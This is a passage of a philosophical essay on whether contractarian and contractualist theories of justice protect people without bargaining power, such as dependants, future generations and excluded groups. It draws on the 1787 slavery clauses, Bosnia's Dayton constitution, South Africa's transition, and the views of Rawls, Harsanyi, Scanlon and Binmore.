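They would have a reason to include C if they had to agree on premiums before knowing their own condition. A contractualist can ask them to reason this way, arguing that nobody could reasonably reject the result, but must then explain why the same argument does not cover every other kind of bad luck. A contractarian has no obvious way to make people ignore what they know. C could also be insured if her parents had bought a policy before her birth, when they did not know how healthy she would be. But they would have done so out of love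 for her, and a child whose parents bought none would be no better off.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis question whether a contract has to be a bargain. Contract law in every American state except Louisiana requires each side to receive something in exchange, but they trace this requirement to the nineteenth century and see no need for philosophers to adopt it. They see the social contract as a way to build trust. Where people trust one another, they spend less on enforcement and take more risks for the common good. A disabled person who depends on others can contribute by putting aside the fear of betrayal and trusting them. Silvers and Francis argue that she need not repay each carer directly, since her trust benefits the whole cooperative scheme.

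A society surely gains when its members trust each other, but Eriksson questions how much of that gain comes from people like C. Healthy people can be trusting too, and disabled people vary in how trusting they are, as everyone does. The others would have to value C's trust at more than the cost of her care, which seems unlikely.

A more persuasive argument connecting trust with C's treatment is that people who see a community care for someone who can never repay it have some evidence that it will not abandon them either. This would give even a selfish person a reason to support her. But a rule that protects everybody who has ever worked may reassure people just as much, and it leaves out C. Silvers and Francis could reply that they never assumed people were purely selfish. They want the contract to let people act out of regard for others, which makes their theory more humane but also less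 of an answer to someone who feels no such regard.

A person might also contribute by obeying the law. Eriksson answers that others will give her only as much for her obedience as they would lose from her crimes, so a person's share of resources would depend on her capacity for extortion. C has no such capacity, so at most she could expect others to leave her in peace if she did the same for them, and she would still have nothing to eat.

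### Protection through people who care

Someone with no bargaining power may matter to someone who has it. In an example from Andrew Cohen, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. She accepts. If Jane later hurts Rosko, she wrongs both Bob and the dog, who now has standing of his own even though he took no part in the agreement.

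Cohen's argument requires people to bring their affections to the bargain, which many contractarians forbid. Julia Tanner objects that it also makes Rosko's standing depend on what other people happen to care about. They may protect only certain kinds of animals, and only when this does not conflict with their other interests. Disabled people face the same problem. Eriksson points out that most parents love their disabled children but usually die before them, and there may be nobody left who cares enough to insist on protecting them.

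The arrangement can also damage the relationship it depends on. Eriksson describes someone who will lose her livelihood if her provider stops feeling loved. She can hardly risk being in a bad mood or asking to be left alone, and she may have to put up with a provider who treats her badly.

Another problem is that people who bargain for a dependant may have to provide for her out of their own share. Suppose, in the example of the farmers, that C is B's daughter and needs 10 units a year. B values a unit for her as much as a unit for himself, and he refuses to sign any agreement that does not give her the 10. Under the Nash solution A still gets 65, and B and C have 35 between them, so B keeps 25 and his daughter's 10 units come entirely from his share. This supports Kittay's complaint about the people who look after dependants.

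Indirect protection works better when the other side has to give up little. Jane gives up almost nothing by not kicking Rosko, so Bob can get her to promise that by offering little in return. Getting her to pay the vet would be much harder.

Some philosophers would still object if C received everything she needed in this way, because she would have it as a favour to her father. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, rejects what he calls *differential inclusion*, which brings in people who cannot make agreements but gives them a lower status than those who can. He would relax the entry requirement so that anyone with whom we can share goals in the right way counts as an equal. This would include children and many people with cognitive disabilities who could never negotiate a contract, but perhaps not C, if her disabilities prevent her from sharing any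 goal. Cook's proposal is also contractualist, since it starts from duties people have to one another through their relationships and not from what each can gain.

### Duties of humanity

Robert Sugden thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019), he argues that C's neighbours have a duty to help her, but that it is a duty of humanity rather than justice. For Hume, "justice" was just the usual name for the rules that secure property, trade by consent and promises. Self-interest explains how those rules began. A father's duty to look after his children originates in natural affection instead, but is no less strict than the duty to repay a debt. A duty of humanity also need not be left to private charity. In Hume's time, the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local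 property taxes.

Sugden tells a plausible story about how people like C might come to be included. In some British working-class communities before the welfare state, workers took up a collection whenever one of them was too sick to work. Anyone who refused to give lost his claim to help until he had contributed again. Two selfish workers would never have started such a scheme with somebody who could not contribute. But once the scheme existed, it was a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". It would have seemed inhumane to turn away a neighbour who failed to qualify through no fault of his own. As long as there were not too many such neighbours, each worker would then have a selfish reason to follow the wider rule. Sugden suggests that nobody could ask for more than this.

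Eriksson wants C to be able to make a claim of justice rather than rely on benevolence. She illustrates the difference with five friends who grow tomatoes together. An outsider may ask for some of the crop, but it would be odd for him to call the friends unjust for keeping it. She thinks the complaint would seem less odd if he would have liked to help but could not, and less odd still if he has no other way to live. She argues that in politics a charge of injustice carries more weight than a charge of meanness, because it appeals to citizens' equal status and the state's impartiality. People who have to rely on benevolence seldom get enough to live with dignity.

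Much of this dispute is about terminology. If the law entitles C to care and taxpayers have to provide it, she does not depend on anyone's mood, whatever philosophers call the duty. But under Sugden's answer, self-interest explains only some of the rules that people should live by, and C's protection comes from sympathy, which contractarians had hoped to do without.

Sympathy can also fail. Hume wrote that European settlers were tempted to see the native peoples of America as something like the weak creatures he had imagined, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The settlers were wrong, because the native peoples could both cooperate and resist. But the example still shows that compassion offers little protection against people who do not feel it.

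### Children, animals and future people

Most children are easy to include because they will one day be providers. Adults who expect to grow old have a selfish reason to feed and teach them, and Vanderschraaf's punishments would discourage anyone from refusing. But that reason applies only to children who will grow up able to contribute. A child with a fatal illness is in the same position as C, and has to rely on her parents' love or the humanity of others. This seems morally mistaken, since few people think a dying child has a weaker claim to be fed than her healthy brother.

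Vanderschraaf also has trouble excluding animals. If members of the community have to contribute only when they can, a cow that cannot choose to contribute seems to qualify just as C does. He has conceded that a theory without the contribution requirement risks including too much, perhaps even embryos and some animals. He expects communities to draw the line around human beings because that line is conspicuous. He may be right, but the line between people who can work and people who never will is also fairly conspicuous.

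Insurance doesn't protect animals, because people don't risk becoming animals. Trust helps a few, such as a guide dog whose owner needs its confidence, but a farmer doesn't need the trust of a caged hen. Protection by people who care depends on which animals they are fond of, so it tends to favour dogs over hens. Only the duty of humanity applies to any creature that can suffer, and Hume took it to require gentle treatment, which may be compatible with owning and eating an animal.

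Future people can do nothing for the living or against them. Generations that overlap can still cooperate, since parents support children who will later support them. But suppose one generation buries waste that will leak in 200 years. Nobody alive today will meet the victims. The grandchildren of the generation that buried the waste could in principle treat it as guilty and refuse to support it in old age, just as Vanderschraaf's villagers could punish those who give nothing to C. But the grandchildren would have no stronger selfish reason to do so than the villagers have, and a weaker one if the burial also saved them money.

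The insurance argument fails for people who will be born 200 years from now, because nobody alive today risks becoming one of them and they cannot yet offer anyone their trust. Affection for children and grandchildren may protect people for the next century or so. Those born later would have to depend on the humanity of people who will never meet them.

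## People who are kept out of the negotiation

Unlike people who will be born in 200 years, many living people could attend a negotiation held today, but others keep them out, often because excluding them gets those others a better agreement.

Suppose the two farmers have another neighbour, D, who farms downstream and earns 30. He is healthy, works hard and would keep a bargain. A and B's rule about water leaves him enough for his crops. Then A and B discover that they could raise their combined output from 100 to 112 by taking nearly all the water. This would cut D's income to 5.

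| | A | B | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Water rule | 65 | 35 | 30 | 130 |
| Water rule and diversion | 71 | 41 | 5 | 117 |

A and B each gain 6 units from the diversion, but the three farmers together lose 13. The new division still meets all of Nash's conditions, which apply only to the people in the negotiation.

B may have got poor terms under the water rule, but he gained by it. D receives no offer and ends up worse off than if A and B had never spoken. Dividing the surplus more fairly between A and B would not help D. It might even hurt him, because B is poor and the diversion gives B a reason to keep D out.

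Admitting D to the talks would be only limited help to him. He loses 25 from the diversion and the others gain only 12, so he can pay them to leave the river alone. But if A and B negotiate as one side and may take the water if the talks fail, D pays them 18.5 under the Nash solution and keeps 11.5. With a right to his water, he would keep all 30. An excluded party therefore needs a secure fallback in case the talks fail, as well as a place in them.

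### The racial and sexual contracts

Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people have had a real agreement with one another, sometimes explicit but more often implicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the agreement's moral, political and epistemological terms. The moral terms require members of the dominant group to value their own lives more highly than other people's. The political terms deprive everyone else of effective power. Under the epistemological terms, members of the dominant group regard themselves as intellectually superior, which gives them an excuse for not asking anyone else to consent.

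Carole Pateman had made a similar argument about men in *The Sexual Contract*, using what she called a conjectural history in which men agree among themselves to rule women. Marriage shows how this differs from an ordinary bad bargain. Under the old English common law, a woman could agree to marry, but she had no say in the law that set the terms, which gave her husband control of her earnings and most of her property.

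Mills and Pateman use the contract to explain and condemn domination, so they avoid Hume's objection to historical contracts, that our ancestors' consent cannot bind us. A harder question is whether an implicit agreement differs from a custom that suits the people who follow it, since such a custom can last without anyone agreeing to anything. Still, calling the arrangement a contract draws attention to who benefits from it and to the fact that they could stop following it.

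Pateman thinks contract theory essentially permits domination. Mills thought one could save it by starting from existing injustice and asking how people ought to end it. But he assumed that people are moral equals, which makes his own theory contractualist.

### When domination pays

Contractarians call excluding people from the negotiation irrational because it wastes a surplus. American slavery is a good test of this argument because economists have tried to measure the waste.

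In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) used the 1860 census to model the American economy and simulate emancipation. Total output rises by 9.1 percent, partly because freed people leave farming and move north. The welfare gain for the enslaved is equivalent to a pay rise of nearly 1,200 percent. Slaveholders' profits disappear, and free workers lose 0.7 percent because freed people compete with them in more attractive places and trades.

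Slavery wasted a great deal, but slaveholders did not bear the loss. Using records from army forts that hired both free and enslaved workers, Allen and colleagues estimate that owners took 82 percent of the value of a slave's work. A larger economy would not have compensated the owners for losing that income.

*One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan 2025) gives a reason to doubt that freed people could have compensated their former masters, even if, as a contractarian can argue, they gained enough to do so and still come out far ahead. It measures the gain from freeing one person as the cost that slavery imposed on that person minus what the enslaver paid for the labour, including the price of owning the worker. It puts the total gain at the equivalent of a 4 to 35 percent rise in national productivity. But output itself fell, and most of the gain was relief from suffering, which freed people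 could not hand over as payment.

The two studies differ about output because Allen and colleagues simulate emancipation without a civil war in an otherwise efficient economy, whereas Hornbeck and Logan refer to the decline that actually followed. Even if output had risen, enslaved people could hardly have paid for their freedom in advance, because they owned almost nothing. A promise to pay afterwards would have raised the problem in Gauthier's story of the masters and slaves, where people have no reason to keep paying once they are free.

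White workers who owned no slaves were in something like B's position. Their loss of 0.7 percent from emancipation suggests that they gained very little money from slavery, and Allen and colleagues cite evidence from the border between slave and free states that free people preferred to live on the free side. The same calculation applies within a household. An English husband before 1870 could claim his wife's wages. The couple might have earned more if she had been free to choose her work and keep her pay, but he might have had less. The dominant can be called irrational only where they would themselves gain from the change, and they may well not.

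### The slavery clauses of 1787

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution left an unusually full record of a bargain that harmed people excluded from it. About 25 of the 55 delegates owned slaves, according to Teaching American History's *Wednesday August 22 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. Nearly a fifth of the country's people were enslaved, and none of them had a representative at the convention.

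CSAC's *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025) reprints what the delegates said about importing slaves. John Rutledge of South Carolina told them that religion and humanity had nothing to do with the question and that "Interest alone is the governing principle with Nations". He pointed out that more slaves would produce more goods for northern ships to carry. Like the diversion of the river, the slave trade harmed people who had no part in the negotiation, and here the northern states would share the proceeds.

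Rutledge and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney also threatened that their state would stay out of the union. James Wilson of Pennsylvania and John Dickinson of Delaware doubted the threat. Some southerners had said their states would probably soon stop importing slaves anyway, and Wilson argued that, if so, those states would hardly refuse to unite because Congress might ban the imports. Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who called the slave trade iniquitous, thought it better to let the southern states import slaves than to lose those states.

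Gouverneur Morris then suggested sending the slave trade to a committee together with taxes on exports and laws on shipping, since these "may form a bargain among the Northern & Southern States". According to the National Park Service's *August 29, 1787*, the North got the power to pass trade laws by a simple majority, and Congress could not ban the slave trade until 1808. The committee had proposed 1800, but Pinckney asked for eight more years and won by seven states to four, with the votes of three New England states. A few weeks later Rutledge had the clause protected from amendment until 1808.

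Virginia voted against the extension, but self-interest may explain that vote too. Pinckney observed that Virginia had more slaves than it wanted, and that their value would rise if imports stopped.

The Constitution also made the excluded people's position worse. It counted three fifths of the slaves when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives, so a master who imported more of them gained votes. Morris attacked this rule on 8 August and moved to count only free inhabitants, but lost by ten states to one. Another clause required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. This worsened the slaves' fallback, since reaching Massachusetts no longer made them safe. They also had less power to threaten, because northern militias would have to defend the South against what Morris called "those very slaves of whom they complain".

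The delegates adopted the fugitive slave clause unanimously and without debate. In *The Cost of Compromise and the Covenant with Death*, Finkelman (2011) says that the South gave nothing in return, though the National Park Service thinks the clause may have been part of the bargain over trade. Finkelman also says that the rule for amendments, which requires approval by three quarters of the states, gave the slave states a lasting veto. If all fifteen slave states that existed in 1860 had stayed in the union and refused, it would have taken forty-five free states to abolish slavery by amendment.

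### Rotten compromises

Avishai Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, argues that people should refuse rotten compromises even for the sake of peace. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. He accepts that other compromises may be worth making for peace even if they are unjust or shabby. But a rotten compromise undermines the assumption on which he thinks all morality rests, that people owe one another something simply because they are human.

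Margalit notes that the victims of a rotten compromise are usually not parties to it. But exclusion alone does not make a compromise rotten. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed to give Hitler part of Czechoslovakia without letting the Czechoslovaks take part. Margalit considers the agreement rotten because of who Hitler was, and says the same transfer to a decent German government would not have been rotten.

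In the American case, he thinks it is fair to hold the framers to account because abolition was already a real option in 1787. If they believed in good faith that a union would end slavery sooner, that counts in their favour, but only if the end would come within about a generation. He calls this the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the promised land, and he holds that nobody may impose such a sacrifice on others.

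The 1808 clause falls near the limit of twenty years or so, but it promised only that Congress could then ban the import of slaves. In his later lecture *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), Margalit said that a promise to abolish slavery by that date would have made a very strong case for the union. Because there was no such promise, he compared the compromise over slavery to a cockroach that ruins a whole bowl of soup.

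The delegates' expectations are harder to establish. Sherman believed that abolition was advancing and that the states would gradually complete it. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut predicted that cheap free labour would make slaves useless. But Pinckney had demanded security against emancipation as early as July, and he told the convention frankly that South Carolina would not stop importing slaves any time soon. Margalit also relies on Madison's remark that twenty years would do all the mischief one could fear. The Quill Project's *25 August* reports that the historian Mary Bilder suspects Madison added or altered the remark after the convention, probably in 1789.

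Refusing such a deal may not help its victims. Levinson (2011), in *Compromise and Constitutionalism*, acknowledges that anti-slavery founders would have said they had to protect slavery to create a country and probably to avoid wars. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina, who said he opposed slavery, thought it more humane to admit South Carolina and Georgia on their terms than to exclude them. Outside the union, they could have kept importing slaves for as long as they liked.

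Finkelman answers that the Civil War came anyway and killed some 620,000 people. This is a fair reply to those who praise the compromise for keeping the peace, but it relies on hindsight. Refusing to compromise might have led to an earlier war, or to two countries, one of them committed to slavery. It might also have shown that the slave states were bluffing.

In 2006 Margalit allowed a rotten compromise if it is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation, and he admitted that it had been an overstatement to rule such compromises out "come what may". This exception seems right, but it replaces a ban with a judgment about which outcome would be worse, and somebody has to make that judgment. In 1787 the people who judged that the union would be better for the enslaved would not be the ones to suffer if they were wrong, and many of them profited.

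The defence from necessity also covers only the concessions that the threat required. Even if South Carolina would have left over the slave trade, it might have stayed without the eight extra years of trade or the clause on fugitives. The fugitive clause passed without debate, so nobody found out whether the state would have left over it.

### Bosnia's three peoples

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war in Bosnia and Herzegovina that had killed about 100,000 people. One of its annexes is the country's constitution, which names Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". The presidency has one member from each group, and the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament, has five from each. Everyone else, including Jews, Roma and people who decline to choose a group, belongs to the "Others" and may not serve in either.

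This follows the pattern of an agreement at other people's expense, although it is nothing like slavery and would pass Margalit's test. Each of the three peoples had an army and could have restarted the war, so peace required its consent. The Jews and Roma had no army. They could have served well as presidents or legislators, but including them offered the three sides little and would have upset the balance among them. The argument about wasted gains has hardly any force here, because each side valued the seats mainly for keeping them from its rivals.

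Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), the Court held in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) that the constitution violated the European Convention on Human Rights by barring people who did not identify with one of the three peoples from standing for these offices. The judges accepted that the need to end a brutal war could explain why the other communities had been absent from the talks, but they thought the country had since made enough progress to find a form of power-sharing that did not exclude anyone completely.

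Bosnia is legally bound to carry out the judgment, but doing so requires amending the constitution, and the House of Peoples must approve any amendment. Its members hold seats that the present rules reserve for them. For some years the European Union made progress on the judgment a condition of closer ties, but from 2014 it gave priority to economic reform. Bosnia held general elections in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022 with the restrictions still in place.

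Slaven Kovačević then complained as a voter that the combination of ethnic and territorial rules had prevented him from voting for the candidates of his choice in 2022. A chamber of the Court ruled for him in 2023, but the Grand Chamber declared his application inadmissible on 25 June 2025 and the Court published its full reasons that October. It found that he had abused the right of petition and was not a victim of discrimination, according to FENA's *European Court of Human Rights publishes written judgment in the Kovačević case* (2025). According to the European Court of Human Rights' official summary, *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), his complaints aimed to change the constitutional structure in general and amounted to an abstract critique of the law.

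That judgment is final, but it concerns who may bring a case, so Sejdić and Finci's victory still stands. Before the full reasons appeared, Joseph Marko warned in *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the decision would probably weaken the earlier rulings in practice. A reply on Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that he had overlooked important context about Kovačević's standing. Either way, it is now harder for a voter to bring a case to the Court than for a candidate whom the constitution bars. Sixteen years after their victory, Sejdić and Finci still depended on opponents of the right they had won to put it into effect.

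### How South Africa's majority gained a place

South Africa also began with a bargain that left people out. The treaty that ended the Boer War in 1902 postponed deciding whether Africans could vote until the defeated Boer republics had self-government, which meant government by whites. The 1983 constitution gave separate chambers of parliament to people the state classified as Coloured and Indian, but none to the Black majority.

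In February 1990 South Africa's President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela. The negotiations that followed produced an interim constitution in 1993, an election open to all adults in 1994, and a permanent constitution with an extensive bill of rights in 1996.

The government opened these talks partly because, by 1990, it and the ANC could each make the future intolerable for the other. The ANC could not defeat the army, but the economy depended on Black workers, whose unions had won legal recognition from 1979 and who could shut down the mines. Revolt in the townships from 1984 made the country expensive to police. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and sanctions followed. The end of the Cold War weakened the government's claim to be holding back communism, and also deprived the ANC of Soviet support.

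The majority used the same power during the talks. When the talks broke down in 1992, largely over how much of a veto the white minority would keep, the ANC and the unions called a general strike, and within weeks the two sides had agreed that an elected assembly would write the constitution. The contractarian argument about wasted gains now applied to the rulers themselves, because the people they excluded had made exclusion do the rulers more harm than good.

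White South Africans had reason to fear what a majority would do once it governed, because a party gaining power cannot bind itself to keep its promises. The negotiators dealt with this by agreeing on 34 principles in advance and giving a new Constitutional Court the power to reject any constitution that broke them. The court rejected the first text in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December. The ANC also offered to share power for five years and to protect the jobs of existing civil servants.

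The settlement has lasted. When the ANC lost its majority in 2024, it accepted the result and formed a coalition. But about 14,000 people died in political violence during the negotiations, and the constitution's protection of property left most land and wealth distributed as they had been under apartheid, with only slow reform since. The majority negotiated political equality but gained much less on the economy, where the minority could still withdraw its capital.

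Bosnia's Jews and Roma cannot exert this kind of economic pressure. They are too few to stop an economy by striking, and no bank has called in a loan because of how they are treated. But the South African constitution did protect some people with equally little leverage. It was the first in the world to forbid discrimination based on sexual orientation, after gay activists who had fought apartheid persuaded the ANC to support the clause.

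## Agreements that remove bargaining power from the choice

Several philosophers have tried to protect people without bargaining power, such as Bosnia's Jews and Roma, by redesigning the agreement so that nobody can use power to get better terms.

Rawls explained the need for this by pointing to a flaw in John Locke's social contract. Locke's parties start with equal rights but know their own sex, wealth and talents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Locke assumed that most of them, including all women and every man with too little property, would rationally give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of government. The result would be a constitutional monarchy in which only a small class of propertied men could vote. Rawls blamed this outcome on what the parties knew, which let the wealthy use their threat advantage.

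### Two veils of ignorance

Rawls therefore has the parties choose principles of justice from an *original position*, behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or values. They also know that they will want *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities, income and the conditions of self-respect, whatever their aims turn out to be. Someone who cannot tell whether she owns A's farm or B's has no reason to hold out for A's 65 units. Rawls argued that the parties would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then allow economic inequalities only where these make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

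The economist John Harsanyi used a thinner veil. His chooser knows everybody's circumstances and desires, but not which of these people she will be. She assumes an equal chance of being each of the n people, so her expected utility under a rule is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

and she picks the rule with the highest average utility.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 10 belong to a religion that requires animals to be slaughtered without stunning, and the other 90 dislike the practice. The invented scores below stand for how well each person's life goes.

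| Rule on slaughter | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Limits, such as a 40-second test | 74 | 60 | 72.6 | 60 |
| Ban | 78 | 20 | 72.2 | 20 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks the limits. Someone who wanted the best result for the worst-off would pick the rule without limits. Rawls's parties compare primary goods rather than welfare, but they reason similarly about religion. Any of them may belong to the minority, so they refuse to risk their freedom of conscience. They would therefore reject the ban, though perhaps not the limits.

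Harsanyi's answer also depends on the size of the minority. If it had only 5 members, the ban would have the highest average, at 75.1 against 73.3 for the limits. Each member would care as much as before and nobody would have threatened them, but there would be fewer of them. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious and envious preferences from the sum. That would help a minority that other people simply hate, but not this one, because concern for animals is neither malice nor envy. Rawls objected more generally that a thin veil takes people's desires as given, including racial prejudices acquired under segregation.

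Rawls's rule, which maximises the lowest share, can seem extreme. Suppose the two farmers can either have 60 and 40 units, or share a smaller harvest equally and have 42 each. Rawls's rule selects the equal split, which takes 18 units from A to give B 2 more. Harsanyi's chooser prefers 60 and 40, even if utility rises only with the square root of income. Rawls replied that his parties choose once, for their whole lives, and that the veil leaves them no basis for assigning odds. The game theorist Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, thinks Rawls avoids Harsanyi's conclusion only by abandoning orthodox decision theory.

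In 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey put groups of American undergraduates in a simulated original position. The groups preferred to maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor, rather than adopt either rule, and fewer than 5 percent of the students favoured maximising the lowest share. They were dividing modest sums of money, which people can risk more easily than their religious freedom. But the result suggests that people who don't know their own position want a floor, even without Rawls's extreme caution.

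Both veils protect a weak party such as B, because no party knows its fallback. They also protect D, the farmer downstream who would lose more from the diversion than A and B would gain, as long as the chooser might turn out to be D. But Rawls designed the original position for members of one society, so if D lived across the border, protecting D would take a further agreement. People born later are better protected, because Rawls has the parties assume that all earlier generations followed the principles they choose.

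C, who will always need care, is the hard case. A chooser who might turn out to be C will insist on provision for C, or at least weigh C's needs with everyone else's. But somebody has to decide beforehand whether C is one of the people the chooser might be. Rawls grounds equality in two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming and pursuing a view of one's own good, and C may have neither. Stark reads Rawls as holding that people owe justice to persons as such, whether or not those persons can cooperate. Beaudry, however, argues in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that even recent contract theories either fail to give people with severe intellectual disabilities a robust moral status or make that status derivative or contingent.

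### Reasonable rejection

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism works without a veil of ignorance. The parties know who they are, but each is looking for principles that nobody else with the same aim could reasonably reject. In the simplest cases, they compare the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternative, without adding different people's objections together.

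In the slaughter example, choosing a ban over a rule without limits leaves each member of the minority 50 points worse off, while the opposite choice leaves each of the others 8 points worse off. The minority can reasonably reject the ban, whether it has ten members or five. D can reject the diversion in the same way, since he loses 25 units so that A and B can have 6 each, even though they never invited him to the talks. C would starve under a rule that gave her nothing, while A and B would each lose only a few units by feeding her. She cannot argue her own case, but Scanlon allows that a trustee might object on behalf of someone who can't.

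So Scanlon's test can protect all three kinds of powerless people, but it relies heavily on judgments about who may object and what is reasonable. Scanlon does not let people reject a principle on impersonal grounds, such as the belief that killing animals in a certain way is bad in itself, so a Dutch campaigner could complain only about her own distress, which is not what she cares about. If a trustee could speak for the sheep, their complaint against a rule without limits might outweigh the minority's complaint against a ban. The two sides would probably disagree about whether to appoint that trustee.

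Critics also suspect that the test is circular, since it seems reasonable to reject a principle because it permits something wrong. Scanlon can answer that an objection must cite something other than wrongness, such as pain or the loss of control over one's life. But people have to weigh these objections against each other, and if A's friends do so, her power may still affect the verdict.

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, built on Scanlon's test in *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). He called the contractarian view *justice as mutual advantage*, because it requires terms that give each party at least what it could get by refusing. Under *justice as impartiality*, just terms are those that people could accept if nobody could turn bargaining power into advantage. People keep to these terms because they want to act in ways they can defend to others.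 Barry thought Rawls had mixed the two views, because he designed a choice in which bargaining power has no effect but kept Hume's idea that justice arises among people of roughly similar abilities. Hume's condition could exclude someone like C before the choice behind the veil begins.

### Three objections to impartial agreement

Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements applies to the veil too. Even if A would have accepted equal shares before she knew which farm was hers, B cannot hold her to that now. Rawls could accept the point, since he meant the original position "to help us work out what we now think". If A already believes that luck in land gives her no claim to a larger share, the veil helps her see what follows from that belief. Dworkin himself suspected that Rawls's argument really rested on a right to equal concern and respect. The reply seems sound to me only if A already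 has such convictions.

A loses 15 units by taking 50 instead of 65, so if she is purely selfish she has a reason to refuse. Rawls called such a person unreasonable, which he distinguished from irrational, and he expected few people to be like her. He thought that people normally have a sense of justice, that real amoralists were sociopaths, and that people who live under just institutions tend to come to want to support them. Binmore calls this wishful thinking. He points to experiments in which nearly all subjects end up cheating after playing a prisoner's dilemma for money about ten times. That is fair evidence against relying on goodwill alone, but laboratory subjects have not spent their lives under shared laws that they regard as just.

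Defenders of impartiality can add that self-interest also fails to bind the very strong, who can often break a bargain safely. A contractarian can still give a selfish person a reason to take the weak into account when they can hurt her. In *Justice and Constructivism*, Matravers recalls a broadly egalitarian paper on international justice that he wrote with Barry. They concluded that if moral arguments did not move rich countries, suitcase nuclear weapons might alert them to the threat advantage of the poor.

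The third objection comes from people who reject equal standing. An aristocrat who thinks birth entitles him to rule will not agree to choose as though he might have been a servant. A believer who thinks false worship leads to damnation objects instead that the veil makes her ignore the fact that matters most. Matravers says that theorists like Rawls assume the freedom and equality that their procedure is supposed to justify. If so, the procedure cannot settle a dispute about equality, because it already assumes one side's position.

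Rawls replies that he was writing for a democratic society, whose citizens already regard one another as free and equal but share no religious authority. He also argued that careful and honest people will keep disagreeing about religion, because the evidence is hard to judge and their experiences differ. Barry went further, arguing that nobody can be certain enough of a view of the good life to be entitled to impose it on people who reject it. The believer may answer that she is certain, and that Barry's scepticism is another contested view.

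Someone certain of her faith has more reason to listen if she imagines living under rulers who are equally certain of a different one. But this argument from self-interest fails if she expects her own side to rule forever. Then only the belief that other people's convictions deserve the same protection as hers will restrain her, and that belief already grants them a form of equal standing.

The aristocrat cannot escape the problem by asking for a neutral procedure. Bargaining from existing fallbacks assumes that his power may count, which his servants dispute as strongly as he disputes their equality. Their objection does not refute him, but it does mean that disagreement over impartiality is no reason to let the strong set the terms. It also means that defenders of impartiality should argue openly for equal standing instead of presenting it as the result of a procedure.

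### Fairness that power can sustain

Binmore wants to keep the original position without assuming anyone has a duty to honour what people choose there. He thinks the original position is a stylised version of a norm people already use to decide who goes through a door first or how much of a scarce dish to take at dinner. The norm is useful because the folk theorem implies that there are countless stable arrangements, and a shared sense of fairness lets people choose one without conflict.

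Binmore traces the norm to sharing food. A hunter who doesn't know whether he will catch anything tomorrow has a selfish reason to agree that whoever succeeds should share, and his uncertainty resembles a veil of ignorance. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) uses the example of vampire bats, which die if they fail to find blood for several nights running. A bat is much more likely to feed a roostmate that has fed it before, even if they are unrelated.

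Since nobody enforces such a norm from outside, Binmore argues that the choice behind the veil must also police itself. A party who did badly in the imagined lottery over roles could simply refuse to accept the result. With an outside enforcer, he thinks, the veil would lead to a utilitarian rule like Harsanyi's. Without one, it leads to an egalitarian rule under which the gains of two people, whom he calls Adam and Eve, satisfy

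(x_A − s_A) / w_A = (x_E − s_E) / w_E

where x is what each gets and s is what each has under the existing arrangement. The *social indices*, w, express how worthy the society considers each of them, and a person with a larger index gets a larger gain.

In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, Ślepowroński reprints an example in which Adam and Eve must choose one of ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. With equal indices, three rules each select a different place.

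| Place | Adam | Eve | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Egalitarian |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | Nash solution |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | Utilitarian |

A society that considers Adam and Eve equally worthy will choose place 6, where each gains 24. But Binmore expects people's views of worthiness to change over time until the fair outcome coincides with the Nash solution. Adam and Eve will then meet at place 7, where Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20. By then Eve's index will have fallen to two thirds of Adam's, and both will call the result fair.

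Binmore accepts this because he thinks fairness evolved to balance power, not replace it. In his theory, people may divide a new opportunity by their old standards of worth for a while, so Eve, the weaker party, can benefit until those standards adjust to Adam's greater power. But Ślepowroński points out that power also affects the outcome through the existing arrangement, from which people measure their gains. Binmore's own example of a fairness norm includes a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who had better not take too much.

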